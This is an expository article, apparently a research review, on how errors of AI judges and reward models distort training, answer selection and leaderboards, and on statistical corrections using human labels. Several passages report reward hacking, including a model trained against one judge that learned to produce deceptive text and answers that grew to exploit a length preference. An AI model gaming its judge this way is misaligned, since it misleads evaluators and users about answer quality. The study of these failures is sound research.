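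Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges small differences between scores, but also random fluctuations. It doesn't help when every score in a group is the same. If a pass-or-fail judge passes 95% of a model's answers, every answer passes in about two-thirds of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Coarse scores, which made best-of-n selection partly random, can waste training data in the same way.

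### Judges that disagree about the same rubric

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers write a list of criteria for a good answer to each prompt, called a rubric, and have an AI judge score answers against it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on medical prompts with each of five judges, keeping the rubrics the same. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst trained models was about half of the best model's gain from training.

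Averaging two judges' scores didn't help. The trained model scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with both. Liu and colleagues then took the answers on which the two judges disagreed strongly (about 5% of the total) and gave each one the average reward of its group. This makes the advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from these answers. Its score rose to 0.347. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, the score reached 0.364 when Liu and colleagues used the same filter and also gave more weight to the more confident judge.

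Ignoring such answers makes sense, since at least one of the two judges must be badly wrong about them, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than the scores suggest. On a smaller set of medical prompts, filtering out 5% of answers gained 1.6 points over plain averaging, while filtering out 2% lost 4.1 points and 9% lost 1.3. This erratic pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gain. On difficult science questions, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, the filtered pair's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

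The filter also misses errors that both judges make, probably including a preference for long answers. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the model's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. The trained model scored 0.208 with this limit, worse than the untrained model's 0.266, but 0.322 without it. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini kept answers short without lowering the score.

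Summary measures of agreement can also obscure which kind of error a judge makes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight judges decide whether cited sources supported the claims attached to them. They report κ and F1, which falls both when a judge passes bad citations and when it rejects good ones. Two of the judges score almost the same on both measures, but the published figures imply very different TPRs and FPRs.

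| Judge | F1 | κ | Good citations passed (TPR) | Bad citations passed (FPR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 0.59 | about 53% | about 2% | about 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | about 82% | about 14% | about 0.68 |

If the errors were random, GPT-5.4-mini would train a model faster because its J is higher. But it passes several times as many bad citations, and if those have something in common, a model could learn to produce more of them. Leung and colleagues didn't train a model with either judge, so it is unclear which would work better.

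### Does training need an accurate judge?

Earlier studies found that accuracy predicts training results only loosely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data. They treated each in turn as the true reward and used the others to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The τ between a reward model's accuracy and the result was 0.66 for best-of-n selection but only 0.47 for training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

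Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better models than the most accurate ones did. The trained models were small T5 models that wrote long answers to factual questions. The evidence that accuracy itself does harm is thin, because the results were scored by other reward models that were only about 70–78% accurate. The reward models being compared also differed in how long they had trained, so something other than accuracy may explain the pattern.

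Malik and colleagues offer a more plausible account, in which extra accuracy beyond a moderate level helped selection but not training. Their benchmark mostly asks a reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-n selection. They then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO. Low benchmark scores went with weaker results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good models.

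The results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the model in training, or had learned from a different collection of prompts. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores brought little or no improvement. Razin and colleagues likewise found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the model in training.

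*EvoLM* by Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) reports an even starker case, in which a reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 trained a Qwen model to an average of 59.7% across 12 benchmarks, the lowest of all the methods compared. Li and colleagues' own method reached 69.3%, using a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters and rubrics written by the model in training. That model learned to write rubrics that helped the judge tell the model's current answers from its earlier, presumably worse ones. Li and colleagues were testing their own method, and the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings, but the reward model's high benchmark score didn't guarantee good training.

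When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy only on answers from the model they were training, its rank correlation with PPO results barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.65. This seems to conflict with the emphasis on the model's own answers, but their reward models all came from the same base model and differed only in how many labels were flipped, so there was no mismatch to detect.

A judge must pass right answers more often than wrong ones. Fewer random errors make training faster, but high average accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient. The judge must rank the current model's own answers to the same prompt in roughly the right order, with scores far enough apart to learn from. It must also have no flaw that lets the model score higher with a bad answer than with a good one. An agreement rate can't rule out such a flaw, because the answers that exploit it may be rare or absent until training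 makes them common.

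## What happens when one judge both shapes the models and ranks them?

JuStRank's best τ, 0.83, comes from one judge's ranking of 59 systems. A similar result would hold for next year's systems only if the judge's errors balanced as well across them. Developers can unintentionally upset that balance by training on the judge's scores or letting the judge choose which answer a user receives, because their systems then give more of the answers that the judge overrates.

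### How selection makes random errors one-sided

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus a random error. With enough prompts, these errors don't change the ranking until one system starts using the judge for best-of-n selection. An answer can score high because it is good or because the error favors it, so the selected answers tend to have both higher quality and more favorable errors.

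Let σ be the standard deviation of the judge's scores for one system's answers to the same prompt, and let ρ be the within-prompt correlation between score and quality. If both are normally distributed, selection raises the system's average score by cσ, where c depends only on n and is about 1.03 for four answers. The rise splits into

ρ² · cσ (better answers) + (1 − ρ²) · cσ (lucky errors).

This example uses σ = 10 and ρ = 0.6, a higher correlation than all but one of Landesberg's judges reached. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average score by 10.3 points but quality by only 3.7. In the table, system A starts at 60 and system B at 65, and only A uses selection. The other judges have the same σ and ρ as the first.

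| Who scores the systems | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7 | 65 | B |
| The judge that A uses for selection | 70.3 | 65 | A |
| Another judge, with independent errors | 63.7 | 65 | B |
| Another judge, whose errors correlate with the first judge's at 0.39 | 66.3 | 65 | A |

All three judges ranked B first before A adopted selection, so a check at that point would have found perfect agreement with people. Adding prompts afterwards doesn't help, because the extra 6.6 points are a bias in A's favour. A different judge helps only if its errors are independent enough. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a labelling task.

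### From a validated judge to a distorted leaderboard

Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this could happen to a whole field. The paper is about search engines and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes an answer that cites them. A judge can serve as an evaluator, scoring the output of finished systems, or as a component inside a system, where it reorders search results, filters training data or supplies training labels. The same model with the same instructions can do both, since both roles involve deciding which passages are relevant.

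Dietz describes a spiral with four steps:

1. Researchers find that a judge agrees with human assessors on existing systems, few of which contain a judge, and treat it as validated.
2. Developers add judges to their systems, which improves the results even when people assess them.
3. As the practice spreads, more systems share the judge's errors, and the leaderboard increasingly measures how closely a system matches the judge.
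4. Companies and researchers adopt systems that the leaderboard ranks too highly.

A companion article, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, adds that the drift goes unnoticed because the leaderboard looks fine throughout. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the weakness in the first step the "Old Systems" trope.

Dietz illustrates the end of the spiral with BM25, a classic keyword search method. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, however bad those results were. The paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier ones for its evidence.

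### Reranking every entry with the judge

The main experiment comes from Clarke and Dietz, who used the 2024 TREC contest in which Umbrela had ranked 75 entries much as people did. To simulate every entrant using Umbrela as a final step, they reordered each entry's passages by Umbrela's relevance labels, then scored the new lists once with the same labels and once with human ones.

| Entries that people ranked highest | τ before reranking | τ after reranking |
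|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Umbrela put 18% of the pairs in the top 60 in the wrong order, up from 8%. Among the top five after reranking, it reversed seven of the ten pairs (τ = −0.40), though a random order would do as badly about a quarter of the time.

The scores themselves changed more. Twelve entries now scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. With human labels, the same entries scored between 0.68 and 0.72. That range is narrow because reranking made the entries more alike in real quality, which also explains some of the fall in τ. The simulation is an extreme case, since the system and the evaluator used exactly the same labels.

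Two real entries from Clarke's team used judges that were similar but not identical to Umbrela. The team designed one entry to exploit the automatic evaluation, and Umbrela ranked it 5th while people ranked it 28th. The other entry reranked the organisers' baseline, which moved it from 7th to 3rd by Umbrela's labels and from 9th to 4th by people's. Reranking also consistently improved the simulated entries according to human labels. Using a judge inside a system can bring a real improvement, a misleading one or a mixture, and the judge's own scores aren't enough to tell which.

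In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on systems that write reports with citations. An AI judge scored their system, Crucible, on whether its reports covered a list of facts drawn up by people and whether its citations supported its sentences. When they gave Crucible both the list and the judge's instructions, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. That amounts to leaking the answer key, so the result shows only how far a leak can inflate the scores.

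A more realistic version used the judge's instructions only to discard sentences with weak citations. In one 2025 TREC contest, this filter raised the judge's score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and every approach that used it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another contest that year, human annotators' scores for citation support ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across approaches. The contests set different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a judge that gives every approach a nearly perfect score can't rank them, even if the filter improves the citations.

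### Judges scoring rankers built on language models

A system can also benefit from sharing errors with a judge it has never used. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* tested this with seven programs that use language models to reorder search results, six with older open models and one with Gemini 1.5 Flash. For comparison, it included six "oracle" rankings built from human relevance labels. One puts the passages in perfect order, and the other five swap a few of the best with a few of the worst. The table gives NDCG on 43 queries from 2019, with human labels and with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

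| Ranking of the same 100 passages | Human labels | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect order, best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Weakest language-model ranker | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The judge placed all seven language-model rankers above all six oracles on both the 2019 queries and 54 queries from 2020. Across all 14 rankings, the τ between its ranking and people's was only 0.08 in 2019 and 0.14 in 2020.

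Part of this reversal follows from the design. The perfect ranking comes from the same human labels that score it, so it has the same advantage under human scoring that Clarke and Dietz's reranked entries had under Umbrela's. If the assessors made mistakes, the ranking reproduces them, and a second group would probably score it lower. But labeling mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole reversal.

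The oracles also make it possible to test the judge on small differences when there are no language-model rankers for it to favour. Human labels show a statistically significant difference between every pair of oracles. The judge reversed three of the 15 pairs in 2019 and one in 2020. It also missed a clear difference between two real rankers, which scored 0.731 and 0.673 with human labels but 0.916 and 0.881 with the judge. Dietz expects this problem to grow, because a judge can separate systems only by qualities it can detect, and the best systems will eventually have all of them.

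A preference for AI-written text doesn't seem to explain these results. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, the judge's score for the perfect ranking fell from 0.883 to 0.868.

### Chat models tuned with AI judges

On chat leaderboards, the most direct test is to compare a tuned model's win rate when an AI judge picks the winner with its win rate when people do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a model whose training rewards came partly from an AI judge. The table shows majority verdicts from a small test with non-expert raters.

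| | AI judging | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Ties | 23.3% | 40.6% |
| Losses | 13.3% | 8.7% |
| Win rate, ties counted as half | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Win rate, ties excluded | 82.6% | 85.4% |

The tuned model won 12.6 points more often with AI judging than with human judging, but people declared far more ties. When ties are excluded, the model did slightly better with people. This test therefore confirms the improvement and gives little sign that tuning inflated it.

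An older case suggests a larger gap. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct* (2024) is a Llama model that NVIDIA tuned with a reward model. Its score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard and from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval, both of which use AI judges. On 1 October 2024 it led these two benchmarks and a third AI-judged one, ahead of GPT-4o. Later that month it ranked ninth in Chatbot Arena's human votes, and 26th after an adjustment for style. The reward model wasn't the benchmarks' judge, but both may have favored the same kinds of answers. NVIDIA gives no human rating for the untuned model, so these figures don't show how much of the gain people noticed. Chatbot Arena may also have included strong models that the benchmarks did not.

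*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar pattern without using human votes. Preference tuning improved models on every factor the paper measured, but the gains were very small except in the AI judge's score.

The most extreme result is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An 8-billion-parameter model trained against one AI judge scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts when another AI judge graded it, close to the score of OpenAI's o3. But manual inspection showed that the model had learned to produce deceptive text instead of useful answers.

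### Using a different judge for the ranking

An obvious precaution is to tune with one judge and rank with another. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examined this in machine translation, where systems often generate many candidate translations and use a metric to choose one. When the AI judge Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06. Their score on COMET, a neural-network metric, fell from 81.6 to 80.8, and a measure of overlap with human translations fell from 49.8 to 47.0.

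When COMET was used to choose English–Chinese translations, scores on most other neural metrics also rose, while scores on overlap measures fell. Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human ratings and found that it overrated translations it had helped to choose. A higher score on a related metric can therefore seem to confirm an inflated gain. The distortion was milder when a metric was used only to filter the training data, and scores on most metrics then rose.

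Dietz argues that no safeguard on the evaluator's side can last. Developers can train against a panel of judges as well as a single one, and they can vary the judge's instructions just as evaluators do. They can't build fresh human judgment into a system in the same way, but they can train on past human votes and exploit voters' weaknesses, such as a liking for confident or well-formatted answers, so human rankings can be gamed too.

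### When one judge can do both jobs

The distortion shrinks as the judge gets better at ordering answers to the same prompt. If ρ in the example were 0.95 instead of 0.6, selection would still raise A's score by 10.3 points, but 9.3 of those points would be real improvement. A would then deserve first place, and the judge would overstate its quality by only one point. A judge this close to human preference could both choose the answers and rank the systems without much harm.

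Instance-level agreement therefore also matters for leaderboards. When some systems use a judge to select their answers, the errors left in their average scores depend directly on ρ.

The decisive test is whether the judge agrees with people on the tuned systems. A high ρ on old answers isn't enough, because training can produce kinds of answers that the judge evaluates much less accurately. Researchers would have both people and the judge compare each tuned system with its earlier version and its rivals on the same prompts. If both find similar gains and rank the systems in the same order, using the judge for both training and ranking has done little damage.

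*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) includes part of such a check. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models trained with rewards from an AI judge, without knowing which model wrote each response or how the evaluation judge had scored it. The evaluation judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for graded ratings, was 0.786 between the judge and the authors and 0.807 among the authors. Spearman's ρ was 0.831 and 0.822, respectively.

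This is encouraging, but the comparison covered the evaluation judge, not the reward judge. The study also used responses chosen to span a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations, and it didn't test whether people would rank the 11 models in the same order.

Translation research also offers some support for using metrics both to choose translations and to evaluate the resulting systems. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that metrics still correlated with human preferences when systems used metrics to choose translations, and that choosing with several metrics worked better than choosing with one. The paper still recommends human evaluation of such systems where possible.

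Dietz wants people involved in every evaluation cycle. They would judge output from the current systems, and researchers would check the AI judge against those verdicts before trusting its leaderboard. People would also write new reference material that a language model can't guess from the question, such as lists of facts that a good answer should contain. Finally, researchers would build systems to exploit the judge, so that they find its weaknesses before ordinary developers run into them.

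The WMT translation contest has a version of this problem. In 2025, its organisers released an automatic ranking early so that entrants could write their papers. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their translations, and said that the official ranking, based on human evaluation, would replace it.

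## How should a judge be checked for the use it will have?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample and to check the judge for bias and calibration (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). What to calculate from that sample depends on the decision the judge's verdicts will support.

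| Use | Decision | Errors that do the most harm | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking distinct systems | Which systems are clearly better | Biases towards some systems that exceed the gaps between them | τ with the human ranking, and the average judge-minus-human difference for each system |
| Ranking near-equal systems | Which of two close rivals is ahead | Even small differences in bias, and noise from too few prompts | Share of close pairs in the human order, the number of such pairs, and a bias-corrected interval for each lead |
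| Estimating an absolute score | Whether a system meets a target | Any net bias, even one that all systems share | Corrected score with its interval, and the judge's two error rates on that system |
| Choosing among answers | Which answer the user gets | Wrong order within a prompt, and ties for the top score | Within-prompt correlation, tie rate and recovery, on candidates like those in the product |
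| Flagging single answers | Whether to block an answer or send it for review | False alarms when violations are rare, and missed violations | Both error rates by subject, and the share of flags that are right at the expected violation rate |
| Training | Which answers to reinforce | Features that earn bad answers a high score, and scores too close together | Order and spread of scores on the current model's answers, with new human checks as it changes |

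Bias matters most when a judge is used to give absolute scores. A judge that scores every system five points too high still ranks them perfectly, but it would let a system with a true accuracy of 87% pass a 90% target.

Pooled correlation is missing from the last column because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Landesberg thinks such global measures can still be suitable for comparing whole models. But a researcher who knows which system wrote each answer can measure system-level agreement directly.

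### One sample for several checks

One set of human labels can serve most of these uses. Suppose a team has ten systems and enough money for 1,000 human ratings. It draws 100 prompts at random from the benchmark and collects every system's answer to each prompt. People rate all 1,000 answers without knowing which system wrote them. The judge then scores the same answers, with the instructions it will have in the full benchmark, and the team records the system's name with every score.

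Each prompt now has ten rated answers, which form 45 pairs, so the team can measure within-prompt correlation and simulate best-of-n selection across systems. Each system has 100 ratings, so the team can calculate the judge's bias for that system. The systems' average ratings give a human ranking and a judge ranking of the same ten systems, with pairs of systems ranging from nearly equal to far apart. To test a product that draws all its candidates from one model, the team would need several answers per prompt from that model as well.

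Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the sample is less informative than 4,500 independent pairs of answers would be. Landesberg therefore resamples whole prompts to calculate confidence intervals. For a judge that agrees with people on 85% of pass-or-fail verdicts, 100 labels are enough to estimate its bias for one system to within about eight points either way. That is precise enough to detect a bias as large as the 24.5 points by which GPT-6 Luna overrated Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's data, but not to rank two systems a point apart.

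If people compare answers instead of rating them, the team must choose which pairs of systems to label. Ten systems make 45 pairs, but only nine of those are neighbours in the ranking, so choosing pairs at random would spend most of the labelling budget on easier comparisons. The team can label close pairs more often, as long as it records how likely each pair was to be chosen. If close pairs were three times as likely to be chosen as the others, each should count a third as much in any overall average.

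Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adds several rules for such samples:

- Draw the items for human labelling at random, and label the same items for every system.
- Develop the judge on separate data. Even rewording its instructions after a glance at its disagreements with people makes those labels unsuitable for the final check.
- Collect at least 30 labels per system, and calculate no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.
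- If several people rate each answer, report how well they agree with one another.

The statistical methods need at least thirty labels to work, but thirty may still give an imprecise result. In the example, the uncertainty would be about 14 points either way. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that researchers rarely justify the size of their validation samples, and calculates how many human ratings are needed based on how well the judge's ratings predict them.

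Careful selection of items can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *Metric Match* (2026) uses labels from AI models to pick a representative subset of items, and needed 32.5% fewer human annotations on average to estimate a judge's reliability with a given error. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that ranking subsets by agreement among the models gives the same order as ranking them by agreement between the judge and people. Errors that all the models share could break this assumption.

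### Pairs without names

Some benchmarks contain only pairs of answers and the human choice for each pair, without naming the systems that wrote the answers. This is enough to calculate a judge's accuracy and κ. But if the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs, nobody can tell whether those errors favour one system or cancel out. Without the names, nobody can rank the systems, separate close rivals from distant ones, or correct a system's score either. A benchmark with two answers per prompt also can't be used to test how well a judge chooses among four.

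The AlpacaFarm data include the names, so Gao and colleagues could compare judges before and after adding up the same verdicts. The Chatbot Arena data behind JuStRank lack the prompts and answers. Keeping all of this information takes almost no effort during collection.

### Correcting a score step by step

A small human sample can also correct the scores that a judge gives to a much larger set of answers. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

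corrected score = judge's mean on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled answers.

Suppose systems A and B each give 2,000 answers. The judge marks each answer as pass or fail, and people label a random 200 from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate on the 1,800 unlabelled answers | 62% | 66% |
| Labelled answers that people pass and the judge fails | 18 | 6 |
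| Labelled answers that people fail and the judge passes | 2 | 10 |
| Mean of human minus judge | (18 − 2)/200 = +8 points | (6 − 10)/200 = −2 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 70% | 64% |

The judge agrees with people on 90% of A's answers and 92% of B's, but it ranks the wrong system first. It gives B a 4-point lead, which is statistically significant (95% interval of about ±3 points). After correction, A leads by 6 points.

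The correction is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second term subtracts, on average, whatever the judge adds to the first. This holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the judge scores. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction can make the score less accurate.

With N unlabelled and n labelled answers, the variance of the corrected score is

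Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n.

More verdicts reduce only the first term. The second depends on the number of human labels and how much the judge's disagreements with them vary. In the example, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points, if sampling errors for the two systems are independent. The correction removes the false conclusion that B is better but doesn't quite establish that A is. Establishing that would take about 255 human labels per system, compared with about 470 without the judge.

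The correction needs an extra step for some metrics. In search, people label individual documents, but a score such as the share of relevant documents among the top ten is computed for a whole query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to such scores.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people can need correction. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and used their uncorrected scores to test for differences between groups that were actually equal. For graded ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on the usual scales, which many researchers would call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher κ reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate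 could still be about 37% at a κ of 0.81. These figures depend on the biases Arawjo built into the simulation, so they show that the risk exists but don't estimate its size for a typical judge.

### Labels for every system

The correction for A comes from people's labels of A's answers. Reusing it for B would save money but would assume that the judge treats both systems alike.

In Fiedler's study, two AI judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. One correction to their scores used the same pair of judge error rates for both models, and another used prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points.

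| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction in all four cases, and each time its 95% interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's biology answers than Gemma's. The shared method divides by J, so a small J greatly enlarges any mismatch between the two models. Separate labels gave the right winner in biology, but with a lead nine or ten points too large.

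Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with intervals. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but the lack of one doesn't make it safe to assume them. In maths, the difference was not statistically significant, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a false winner.

A team that adds a new system to its leaderboard therefore has to pay for new human labels. Replacing the judge is cheaper, because the team can run the new judge on answers that people have already labelled.

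### How many human labels can correction save?

In its basic form, the correction can do worse than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

human mean on the labelled answers + λ · (judge's mean on the unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the labelled answers).

At λ = 1 this is the basic correction, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, the best λ gives the lowest variance possible in large samples without further assumptions. If N is now the total number of answers, n labels are then worth

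n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels on one system's answers. For system A, ρ² is 0.63, so its 200 labels are worth about 460.

Adding verdicts can raise this figure only up to a limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method based on a random sample of human labels can multiply the labels' value by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that this factor is at most two when the judge's agreement with people on a system's results is no higher than the system's own success rate. This is usually the case when an older model judges a newer, better one on tasks that are as hard to judge as to do.

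For example, suppose a system succeeds on 95 of 100 answers and the judge is wrong on five. The most useful judge with that error rate rejects all five failures and also five good answers, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In that case ρ² is 0.47, and 100 labels are worth at most 190. If the judge is wrong on ten answers, 100 labels are worth at most about 140.

A judge can have a high agreement rate and still produce no saving. If a system succeeds 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers, the judge agrees with people on 82% of the answers and has no net bias. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are good, so ρ is zero.

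Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings factor on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat requests with expert votes. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers raised the factor somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded two when evaluating Llama-3-70B, but not when evaluating the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies they review, correction rarely added more than 50% to the effective number of labels.

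Collecting more verdicts can alone make up for a judge's errors if those errors favour no system. Without that assumption, someone has to measure the bias, and the number of human labels limits how precisely they can do it.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. At that minimum, the gain in Arawjo's simulations averaged about 1.6 times the human labels. Below a ρ² of 0.2, the judge was not worth using.

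### Methods that give up one of the conditions

The factor-two limit applies to unbiased methods with uniformly random labels. Some methods from 2026 relax one of these two conditions.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a constrained maximum likelihood method that accepts a small bias in exchange for lower variance. The method finds the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make all the labels and verdicts most probable. It considers only judge error rates that are plausible given the labelled answers. For example, if the judge catches 18 of 20 labelled failures, the method assumes that the judge catches between about 78% and 94% of all failures. This constraint keeps the estimate from drifting to unlikely values when there are few labels.

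On toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without such limits. A version that estimates separate error rates for answers on which the judge is more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, and they depend on the true error rates being within or near the chosen ranges. If the ranges are wrong and stay fixed, more data won't remove the bias, and an unbiased method eventually does better. For systems that rarely fail, a wrong range for false alarms is the most harmful.

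*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses the results so far to choose which answers people label next, instead of sampling uniformly. Researchers can stop at any time without invalidating the interval. This guarantee requires some randomness in the choice of answers, but it doesn't require an accurate judge. A worse judge only increases the number of human labels needed. The intervals remained valid in tests where the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.82, and where all the judges failed together on about 8% of items.

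### What correction leaves unchanged

All these methods correct an average. In the example, system A's pass rate rises from 62% to 70%, but the judge's verdicts on its 1,800 unlabelled answers don't change. If the labelled sample is typical, the judge failed about 162 good answers and passed about 18 bad ones among those 1,800. The correction estimates how many verdicts are wrong but doesn't identify which ones.

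A corrected average is enough for a leaderboard, or for estimating how often a system breaks a rule. It doesn't help a user when the judge blocks a good answer. It also doesn't change best-of-n selection or GRPO training, which depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt. To improve individual verdicts, developers have to change the judge, its instructions or its threshold, or send doubtful cases to people.

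### Choosing between judges

There is a strong case for testing judges on whole systems if they will be used for a leaderboard. A judge's errors distort a leaderboard when they all favour one system but not when they cancel out, and a system-level test reflects this difference. The AlpacaFarm comparison showed that selecting a judge by its accuracy on single answers can lead to a different choice.

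Such a test has only one data point per system, so τ is very uncertain when there are few systems. Gao and colleagues note that human labels in instance-level benchmarks are usually of higher quality than crowd votes but cover fewer systems. A researcher may therefore have to choose between careful labels and enough systems to rank.

Instance-level tests are clearly better for checking a judge that will choose answers, provided they compare answers to the same prompt. Landesberg describes four answers with quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the user gets an average quality of about 0.74 instead of 0.90. Landesberg recommends reporting at least the pooled and within-prompt correlations, recovery, and how often the judge picks the best answer.

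Instance-level tests can also narrow down the candidates for a leaderboard judge. They need few resources, and a κ close to zero was enough to identify the worst of Han and Kim's five judges. Among the remaining judges, a small difference in accuracy matters less than how much each judge's bias varies between systems, especially those near the top of the leaderboard. A sample that records which system produced each output lets a researcher measure both.
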